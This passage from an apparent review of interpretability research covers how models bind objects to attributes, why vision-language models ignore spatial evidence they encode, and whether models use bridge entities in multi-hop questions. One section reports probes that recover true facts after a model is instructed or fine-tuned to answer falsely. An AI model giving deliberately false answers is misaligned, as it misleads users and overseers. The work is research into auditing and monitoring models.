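Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what the tags encode. They gave Llama-2-7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with, for example, coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Then they looked for the directions along which the activations at the box's letter in the question varied most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the text.

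When the researchers moved Box Z's activation one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and with two steps it answered "map". The steps were somewhat imprecise, and the model sometimes repeated or skipped an object.

This seems to conflict with a result from Feng and Steinhardt, who moved the apparent positions of the two names past each other, and likewise the countries, and found that the model's answers hardly changed. But position can change while order stays the same, as when filler words at the start of a text move every box to a later position. Dai and colleagues found that their direction closely tracked order but had almost no correlation with position. Also, Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them, so a tag that meant "second pair" would have moved along with its word.

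Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts to mention the coffee and Box Z together without relating them. The order values of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely as before. An auditor who treated matching values as evidence of a relation might therefore conclude that the coffee is in Box Z, even though the text says only that both are lying around.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

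A model that relies only on order should have trouble with long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten kinds of binding task, though they ran all ten on only two of the models. Their method was to patch the activation at the last word of a question, using pairs of texts like these:

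| Place in text | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The first text asks what Tim loves and the second asks what Ann loves. If we move the activation from the second text into the first, the new answer depends on what that activation contains:

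- With a positional mechanism, it contains "second pair", and the answer is "jam".
- With a lexical mechanism, it contains "Ann", and the answer is "ale".
- With a reflexive mechanism, it contains a pointer to the word "pie", and the answer is "pie".

An answer of "tea" would mean that the patch had no effect.

In texts with 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the expected one, as if the position were encoded only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. Models relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive one when it came first. This fits the fact that information in these models flows only forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model's representation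 of "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later.

To check whether the patch moved the answer "pie" itself or a pointer to it, the researchers used a second text whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't occur in the first text. The model didn't answer "cod" after the usual patch, but it did after a patch one layer later. The earlier activation therefore seems to contain a pointer, which fails when the first text has nothing for it to point to.

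They then combined the three mechanisms into a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, respectively. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, and the other two terms each favour a single group. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. The researchers fitted the formula to patched runs of Gemma-2-2B and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out combinations of groups, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

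| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula scores 0.95, while exact position averages 0.44. But more than half of that improvement comes from treating position as approximate, not from adding other mechanisms. Position still matters a great deal in this model, even though it's imprecise.

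The balance also shifts in longer texts. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had also nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

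### A grid of objects and relations

Most of these texts state only one kind of relation, but real texts often state several about the same person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used short stories about three people or things, each with four relations. In one story, Brad, Gary and James each have a city they were born in, one they live in, one they love and one they dislike. Each city has two indices, one for the person and one for the relation, with people and relations numbered in the order they are introduced.

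The researchers predicted these indices from activations in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the same kind of regression as the first step of ICON. A few directions in a middle layer were enough to predict them with an $R^2$ of around 0.95 across 13 patterns of people and relations. Plotted along the two main directions, the cities formed a grid, with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

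The team tested this grid with questions such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. The model has to infer the relation from the example and apply it to Jose. When the team moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid, they found that the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for Jose and "lives in", and fell as the activation moved away. They also moved the relation index of "Perm", the city in the example, by one step. This lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city linked to Jose by the next relation.

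In another test, disturbing the activations within the grid greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. That comparison is rather lenient, because a few random directions among 4,096 are unlikely to affect the model much. The targeted edits that changed the model's answers are better evidence that it uses the grid.

In this account, a model finds an answer by combining two indices into an address, whereas in the account by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, an index is often too imprecise and the model also needs the words themselves. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the lists, since order can become unreliable in the middle of a list and a story about three people has hardly any middle.

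Dai and colleagues chose the form of their questions to stop the model from matching a phrase like "Jose is now living in" with similar wording in the story. Their results therefore show that the model can use the grid, but not how much it relies on it when an easier method is available. They acknowledge that models may use other mechanisms. Repeating the three-way patching test on stories with several relations would help to settle this.

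The grid also seems to record some of a relation's meaning, not just its order. Dai and colleagues wrote stories in which some of a person's four relations had similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another. Jobs with similar relations had similar places in the grid. When the researchers changed which relations were similar, the clusters changed accordingly, so order alone can't explain them.

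### Reading out whole statements

An auditor could check binding by training probes for whole statements instead of single concepts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes both kinds of probe for texts about objects in boxes. For each of 100 possible objects, one probe predicts whether the text mentions it, and another predicts whether it ends up in the box named in the question. In one example, the text mentions nine objects, but only three end up in that box. One of the nine, a jar, isn't in any box, yet the correct output for its "mention" probe is still yes.

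However, the number of possible statements grows quickly. With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 2,500 statements about who lives where. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoid training a probe for each one by building statements from their parts:

1. Four ordinary probes find the names, countries, occupations and foods in the text.
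2. For each country, occupation and food, the method measures how strongly its activation is bound to that of each name.
3. It picks the name with the strongest binding and outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

The second step needs a measure of binding. The researchers first move the tags of two pairs to their midpoints, so that the model can only guess who lives where. Then they push the names' activations in opposite directions by $x$ and $-x$, and the countries' by $y$ and $-y$. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the correct answers afterwards. If the model treats $x$ and $y$ as matching tags, $F$ rises above 0.5. The matrix

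$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

summarises which directions match, and its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to switch pairs. These directions worked even for a third pair, although the researchers had found them using texts with only two. Directions found by a more standard method, which searches for a subspace where swaps succeed, could not switch the second pair with the third.

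The researchers tested the whole method on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gave a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people, six statements in total. They built the probes using only simple template sentences. They also asked the model about each fact directly. In the table, overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either.

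| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Many of the errors came from the ordinary probes. The food probe, for example, found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. But finding the right concepts isn't enough. On the template sentences, each of the four ordinary probes was right at least 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced the binding directions with random ones, a concept audit would have shown no difference, but the method no longer got all six statements right for any text, and the overlap fell to 0.33. That is the score for assigning every property to the same person, which gets three statements right and three wrong.

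The probes were more useful when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues added an instruction to always answer the opposite, which reduced the overlap for direct questions about the stories from 0.98 to 0.48, while the probes stayed at 0.90. The researchers also trained a version of the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Asking it directly gave an overlap of 0.00, while the probes reached 0.68. However, the probes got all six statements right for only 9% of the texts, so a user couldn't rely on the full description of a text.

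The method has trouble with more than two people. In an example with three, its measure of binding didn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though switching their tags had worked. It also depends on fixed lists of names and properties, and it infers the relation from the type of property. A country is always treated as "lives in", so the method couldn't distinguish where someone lives from where they were born. The relation index that Dai and colleagues found could in principle distinguish them.

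Bias can apparently affect how a model represents bindings in a text, as well as how it answers. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that specify the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs, such as a female CEO and a male nurse. The binding measure was less biased than the model's answers, but it was also less accurate when the text went against the stereotype.

Dai and colleagues scored 0.95 with their grid on texts that fit the stereotype and 0.94 on texts that didn't. Both scores are higher than the averages Feng and colleagues reported, though those came from an older model. But the grid may not be easy to use outside such controlled texts. In a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the indices when a passage resembled the examples they had trained on.

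## Relations that are encoded but do not decide the answer

A model can bind the right properties to the right objects and still base its answer on something else. Suppose a vision-language model checks photographs of building sites for workers who are too close to an excavator. It reports a hazard even though the only worker in the picture stands far from the machine. At least three faults could cause this false alarm:

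- The model misses the worker or the excavator.
- It detects both but doesn't encode how far apart they are.
- It encodes the distance, but something else outweighs it in the answer.

The first fault requires a better image encoder, the second requires training on spatial relations, and the third requires a change in how the model gets from its evidence to its answer. We can't tell them apart by measuring accuracy, because they all produce the same wrong answer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tries to separate them in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

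### Moving one worker

Zhou erased all the workers from real construction photographs, then made two versions of each by pasting in one worker, either beside the excavator or far from it at about the same depth. After manual screening, 355 pairs remained. In the prompt, Zhou asked whether the visible worker was close enough for the excavator to strike and allowed only the answers HAZARD and SAFE.

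| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Near scenes called hazardous | 84.5% | 100% |
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74.1% | 100% |
| Pairs in which the near scene scored higher | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Near/far AUROC of the model's own score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Near/far AUROC of a linear probe | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The probe was never trained on one scene of a pair and tested on the other, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the background. Both models therefore contained more information about the worker's position than they used in their answers. InternVL encoded the position better than Qwen but gave worse answers. In the farthest quarter of the far scenes, where the worker stood at least three and a half excavator-sizes away, Qwen still reported a hazard 66% of the time.

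The evidence that missed objects don't explain the false alarms is weaker. Probes detected workers and excavators almost perfectly, but in a separate set of photographs. When Zhou asked Qwen directly about the edited scenes, it confirmed the excavator in 98% of them but the worker in only 55% of the far ones. Zhou argues that missed workers can't explain false alarms because a model that misses the worker has no reason to report a hazard. But Qwen called about three quarters of the far scenes hazardous, so in at least a fifth of them it reported a danger to a worker it had failed to confirm. Those cases are hard to describe as a correctly perceived scene with the wrong verdict.

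### An offset and a shift

Zhou describes the models' scores with a simple formula. Let $S$ be the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, so that the model answers HAZARD when $S$ is above zero. Then

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one. The offset $b$ is the average score of the far scenes, the shift $\Delta$ is the average increase from moving the worker to the machine, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation between scenes.

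For Qwen, $b$ was 0.68 and $\Delta$ was 0.62. Moving the worker raised the average score from 0.68 to 1.30, but the score was positive in both places. For InternVL, $b$ was 8.03 and $\Delta$ was only 1.03. Zhou calls the ratio $b/\Delta$ the prior dominance index, which is 1.1 for Qwen and 7.8 for InternVL.

Raising the threshold to correct for the offset is not enough. For Qwen, a threshold of about 1 would lie halfway between the two averages, but no threshold gave it a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on near and far scenes) above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores vary so much from scene to scene that the variation often hides a shift of 0.62. The prior dominance index does not include $\varepsilon$, so it describes only part of what outweighs the relation.

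To find out where the offset comes from, Zhou also tested the same scenes with no worker at all.

| Average score | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Change from adding a far worker | +1.48 | +3.26 |
| Further change from moving the worker close | +0.62 | +1.03 |

For Qwen, adding a worker anywhere in the scene changed the score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker did, and for InternVL, 3.2 times as much. Removing the worker reduced Qwen's rate of HAZARD answers from 76% to 11%, so the presence of a worker alongside an excavator accounts for most of its false alarms.

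The explanation fits InternVL less well. InternVL called every scene without a worker hazardous, and more than half of its offset was there before any worker appeared. It also reported a hazard in 52% of ordinary photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. Zhou acknowledges that an excavator and a prompt about hazards are enough for InternVL to report a hazard. Since both models received only one task prompt, the study can't show how much of this comes from the prompt's wording.

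### Attempts to remove the offset

Zhou then looked for a part of the network that produces the false alarms. A probe distinguished the far scenes that Qwen got wrong from those it got right with an AUROC of 0.80, but pushing the activations against the corresponding direction changed the share of far scenes called safe by only 0.003. Removing one group of attention heads raised that share by 0.15 but lowered the share of near scenes called hazardous by 0.10. Raising the threshold achieves this trade-off equally well. A stricter search for heads and 101 tests on single neurons also failed. None of these interventions changed any of InternVL's answers.

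One correction did help Qwen. When the near/far probe indicated a far worker, the software pushed Qwen's final activations away from HAZARD. Otherwise, it left them unchanged.

| | Near scenes called hazardous | Far scenes called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Higher threshold | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Correction controlled by the probe | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The paper's headline improvement in specificity, from 0.36 to 0.58, compares the last two rows. This comparison is sensible because anything that makes a model less inclined to report hazards will clear more of the far scenes. However, Zhou trained the probe on near/far labels, so the correction gives Qwen help it didn't have before. Using the probe's answer alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the corrected model. The experiment confirms that the activations contain useful information about distance,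 but an external classifier still has to extract it.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) also found it easier to remove visual evidence from an answer than to strengthen it. They showed eleven open models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on his shoulder. Disabling the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the image's answer reversed 2% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Amplifying such heads recovered only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation. These pictures test objects and not relations, but the results may explain why Zhou's searches failed. The models used the same pathway whether or not the image contradicted the expectation, so there may be no separate mechanism for overriding the image that a researcher could switch off.

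### Lost in the encoder or only unread

A relation can also fail to affect the answer because the later computation can't use it. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) studied this in ten image–text similarity models such as CLIP. These models turn an image and a caption into one vector each and score the match by the inner product of the two vectors. They are known to be bad at distinguishing a dog to the left of a sofa from a dog to its right.

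Some measurements of this weakness are hard to interpret. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, CLIP scored the correct caption above one with a changed spatial relation only 34% of the time. A rate that far below 50% may reflect a bias toward certain wordings. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou avoid this problem by keeping the caption fixed and comparing two images.

They isolate the left–right information by comparing the vector $z(I)$ of an image with that of its mirror image $FI$:

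$$z^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(I) - z(FI)]$$

Any linear readout that distinguishes an image from its mirror image has to use $z^-$. On photographs of two objects, a probe on $z^-$ told left from right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, while the models' own scores stayed at chance. The scores stayed at chance because the difference between a "left" caption and a "right" caption was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates left from right among the images, so the inner product barely reflected the objects' positions. A search through a million captions found a working pair for only one of the ten models.

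A second test, which led to a different diagnosis, used two objects pasted onto a plain background and moved around a common centre in quarter turns. After half a turn, the objects had swapped places. The image vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten models it didn't show which object was in which position. That information was still in the activations for individual image patches, so the models lost it when they condensed the patches into one vector.

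The two results are consistent because the first probe did not have to bind each object to its position. Only one object moves within each pair of photographs, so a probe can succeed by locating that object. The probe failed when the objects swapped places, a test that does require binding.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou recover the relation from the patches without any training. If patch $j$ has activations $p_j$ and horizontal position $x_j$, they compute

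$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\, p_j$$

and normalise it. For "A left of B", they take the inner product of $X$ with the text vector for B minus the one for A, which is high when B's patches lie further to the right. In a collection of 118,287 images, this raised the accuracy of choosing between an image with the right arrangement and one with the reverse from 0.51–0.53 to 0.81–0.96. A person or program has to specify the objects and the relation first.

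Models that generate answers can have a similar problem. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) showed models two overlapping clouds of coloured dots that differed by a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. The clouds contain no familiar objects, so models can't guess the answer from what usually appears together. Four open models scored 47% to 52%, close to chance, although a linear probe at the position where they produce the answer told left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy.

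Fine-tuning fixed much of this. Training only the earlier layers recovered practically all of the possible improvement, whereas training only the last layers recovered at most 17%. The last layers could already use the relation once the earlier layers supplied it in a suitable form. Unlike the rest of the network, a probe can be fitted to whatever form the relation takes. For rotation, part of the problem seems to arise in the image encoders, where probes reached only 57% to 78%.

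Three larger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 77% to 83% on the same kinds of question. Zhou's two models are about the same size as the open models that failed here, so their false alarm rates may not hold for larger or newer systems.

### One spatial judgement and several

Answering a question often requires a model to use a relation as one of several steps. To answer "What is to the right of the white refrigerator?", it has to find the refrigerator, find the object to its right and name that object. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions that come with a list of such steps. They disabled different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

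For multi-step questions with a relation, blocking attention from the answer to the relevant object in the late layers produced the clearest difference between right and wrong answers. For single statements such as "The cat is behind the laptop", the clearest difference usually came from disabling the feedforward computation at the objects' positions in the input. A model may therefore fail at one spatial judgement because it encodes the objects' locations badly, and fail at a longer question because it uses information about the object badly in later layers. But the late-layer effect was modest (a standardised difference of 0.32) and was absent in a second model, LLaVA-1.5.

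On the multi-step questions, removing the object lowered the probability of the correct answer, and slightly more so when the model's answer was wrong. The object had therefore been supporting the right answer even when the model was wrong, and something else seems to have outweighed that support. This is evidence against Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that access to the correct visual information harms performance.

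Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to combine judgements. Four models identified colours, compared quantities, judged positions and recognised partly hidden shapes with an average accuracy of 87% to 91%. When they had to combine these skills to say which side of a picture contained more red circles among partly hidden shapes, they averaged 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning in text before answering raised the share of matched image pairs in which a model got both images right from 21% to 62%. The models evidently had many of the abilities they needed, but combining them took more computation than a direct answer allows.

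### Blocking answers from co-occurrence

A test set can hide all of these failures if the relation is never needed to answer correctly. In Zhou's results on unedited photographs, Qwen reported a hazard in 2% of those with only a worker, 34% of those with only an excavator, and 98% of those with a worker close to an excavator. If a test set used equal numbers of the first two kinds as its safe examples, Qwen would score a balanced accuracy of 90%. But of 70 safe photographs that contained both a worker and an excavator, it recognised only 8 as safe.

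*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In one dataset, every relational question includes distractors that match the target's attributes but violate the relation. In this example, they are red squares that are not left of the circle, so a model that counts all the red squares gets too high a number. Questions with two relations also have distractors that satisfy one relation but violate the other, so ignoring either relation gives a wrong count. A second dataset has no such distractors, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer.

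The researchers trained the same architecture on each dataset. The model trained without distractors was perfect on its own data but scored 49% on the data with distractors and 8% on one set of counting questions with two relations. It still answered every question about colour and shape alone correctly, so a concept audit would have found nothing wrong. The model trained with distractors scored almost 100% throughout.

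Belsare and colleagues used these two models to test whether popular explanation methods reveal the difference. MultiViz, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer, placed about 44% of its highlighting on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP, which scores interactions between words and image regions, gave the shortcut model a slightly better result, 69% against 62% for the sound model. An auditor relying on either method would have had no reason to suspect the shortcut.

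Some of the paper's other criticisms are less convincing. It treats any highlighting of a distractor as an error because distractors don't affect the answer. But moving a red square from the right of the circle to the left would change the count, so a sound model has to check where every red square is. Another method, EMAP, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interactions between image and text. The paper calls this a hallucination, but counting red squares does require both the question and the image, even though it doesn't require the relation. A high interaction score may therefore be accurate and still be a poor test of relational reasoning.

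### What a probe for the relation can establish

An auditor who had probed Zhou's models for "near" and "far", as well as for "worker" and "excavator", would still have passed both models. The auditor would have correctly found that the relation was decodable, but would not have learned that it rarely decided the answer.

It is also unclear how general the encoded relation was. On the unedited photographs, all of which contained both a worker and an excavator, the near/far probe's AUROC was 0.52, practically chance. Zhou attributes this to the change from tidy edited scenes to crowded real ones. The probe may also have learned a simpler cue than distance. Zhou's original procedure put the far worker as far from the excavator as the permitted positions allowed, which would often be near the edge of the picture, so the probe could have relied on that position. The study therefore doesn't establish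 whether Qwen encodes the relation in real photographs but ignores it, or doesn't encode it well.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested whether models represent the arrows in simple diagrams and found that their first probes relied on a shortcut of this kind. These probes reached almost perfect accuracy in some places by detecting a colour that happened to be present instead of identifying the object in question. Adding diagrams without the object fixed this. The improved probes could decode an arrow's direction from Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model answered questions about direction with only 54% accuracy. For paths along several arrows, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Disabling the activations with the strongest signal for arrow direction couldn't show whether the model used that signal, because its answers were already close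 to guessing.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that removing image tokens could prevent a model from locating an object but leave its correct answer about the spatial relation unchanged. Probing for exact positions therefore can't replace testing the relation.

Intervening on the relation gives better evidence, but the result can depend on the prompt. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed the encoded position of an object in ten models and checked whether the answer changed with it. Edits in the early layers hardly ever changed the answer, even though those layers already represented the position. Edits in deeper layers changed it in all ten models when the prompt asked for just the answer. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", the same edit almost never changed the immediate answer in eight of them. In one of these models, the edit still raised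 the score of the new answer, but not enough to make it the top answer. When the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the edit again changed the answer in all ten.

A comparison that didn't require a probe exposed the problem in Zhou's models. It measured how much the score changed when a far worker was added and then when that worker was moved closer. An auditor can repeat this with different prompts. The probe is useful afterwards, for deciding whether to improve the model's spatial encoding or the way it uses what it has encoded.

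## Whether intermediate facts are used in multi-step inference

Some questions depend on a fact they don't state. "What is the capital of the country where Sydney is?" doesn't mention Australia, but the obvious way to answer is to go from Sydney to Australia and then from Australia to Canberra. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Australia is its bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning will usually name the bridge entity. If the model has to answer immediately, an auditor has to look for any intermediate step in its activations.

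Studies of such questions report four findings that readers can easily confuse:

- The model knows both facts. It can say which country Sydney is in and what the capital of Australia is.
- The bridge is decodable. A probe or similar tool finds "Australia" in the activations while the model processes the two-hop question.
- The bridge affects the answer. Replacing "Australia" with "Canada" inside the model changes the answer to "Ottawa".
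- The steps occur in order. The model finds "Australia" first and uses it to find "Canberra".

A model may recall an intermediate fact without using it in the next step of inference. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence that models internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that stronger recall helped them use what they knew about his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

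### Skipping the bridge

A model has probably read many texts that mention both Sydney and Canberra. It may have learned a direct association between them, which would let it answer correctly without using the fact that Sydney is in Australia. It may also guess a common answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude questions that models could answer without using the intermediate fact. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data, as well as questions that models could guess. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge between the two facts is a year. Among the remaining questions for which a model knew both facts, the best models answered about 80%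 correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

This filter makes memorised pairs an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models used the bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on invented facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, and on the trivial task of repeating $b$. The networks never saw $a$ and $c$ together. The simplest of them computed

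$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big) W$$

where $E_{x_t}$ is the vector for word $t$ of the question and $W$ turns the sum into a score for each possible answer. Each word therefore adds its own fixed contribution to the scores, and there is no later step that could use a bridge. Yet this network answered two-hop questions well when there was only one kind of first relation, because training had given $a$ a direct link to $c$. Its accuracy declined as the number of first relations rose to nine, and that of standard GPT-2 networks declined in much the same way.

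In this case, the bridge mattered during training but not when the network answered. An auditor who checked only whether the subject and answer had ever appeared together would have missed the shortcut.

### What recent models can answer

Models often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on chains of facts from Wikidata, with written reasoning switched off. They excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. Working from memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, although they knew every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three answered every two-hop question correctly.

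Supplying the facts doesn't always help this much. In another test by Detkov and colleagues, the prompt listed the links among 50 to 60 points, and the same three models named a point exactly two links from a given start only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder because the links have no labels and the model has to exclude points that are also direct neighbours. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and listed who was born in the same year as whom. No model trained on a trillion words or word pieces reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained background text.

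Larger commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt used questions whose intermediate answers are numbers, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
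| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers add no information, but they give a model more positions at which to compute, and they raised Gemini's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60%. Gemini's scores are somewhat less certain because its reasoning can't be fully disabled. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

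GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can follow longer chains of inference. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked the model which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The question identified the inventor as the person a city's airport is named after, and Subramani described the city more and more indirectly.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
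|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used 24 prompts, but the software interface reported no hidden reasoning in any sample. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports 100% for Astra and 63% for GPT-5.5 on a lookup task with up to ten hops.

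Astra is unlikely to have memorised an association between Einstein's birthplace and that element. But these tests measure only answers, and Subramani acknowledges that Astra may not go through every step internally.

### Swapping the country

The most direct evidence that a model uses an intermediate fact comes from replacing that fact. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-27B had to continue lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai,", where the correct answer was "Beijing". Other lists paired places with telephone codes, as in "Nantes, 33. Oshawa,". Neither kind of list mentioned a country or explained the task.

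The researchers ran the model on a list with telephone codes, saved the outputs of a few attention heads at the last position, and patched them into a run on a list with capitals. If the heads carried the answer, the patch should have pushed the model towards Canada's telephone code. If they carried the country, it should have pushed the model towards "Ottawa", the answer to neither list.

The results supported the explanation that the model uses the country as an intermediate step. With 20 examples in each list, patching two heads in layer 24 put the other country's capital among the model's top ten answers in at least 73% of cases, and in first place in over 40%. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' outputs were also similar for different cities, universities and landmarks in the same country. This is better explained by a shared representation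 of the country than by the heads carrying "Oshawa" and later layers going straight from the city to Ottawa.

When the list had only two examples, the same patch usually had little effect, even though the heads' outputs still partly distinguished the countries. An auditor could therefore have found the bridge with either list length, but the answer depended strongly on it only with the longer lists. A smaller version of the model, Gemma-2-2B, was much less accurate and had only a weak, noisy version of this mechanism.

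### Heads that might carry the bridge

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for similar heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using questions in five languages. They kept a question only if the model knew both facts and failed two shortened versions of it, one without the subject and one without the first relation. For example, if a model answers "Canberra" to a question that mentions the tennis player Rod Laver and a capital but not Laver's nationality, it probably directly associates Laver with Canberra. Llama correctly answered only 35% of the 10,059 English questions that passed this screening.

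To separate heads that carry an inferred bridge from heads that matter for other reasons, they compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the question gives | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| First hop (FH) | Rod Laver | Laver's country |
| Two hops (TH) | Rod Laver | The capital of Laver's country |
| Second hop (SH) | Australia | Its capital |

A head that carries the inferred country should matter in the first two conditions but not in the last, where the question already names it. The score for head $h$ is therefore

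$$\text{BRS}(h) = z(I_{FH}) + z(I_{TH}) - z(I_{SH})$$

where $I$ estimates how much the model's error depends on the head, and $z$ puts the three estimates on the same scale. The researchers selected heads that scored highly in all five languages and kept those whose removal made correct answers less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's.

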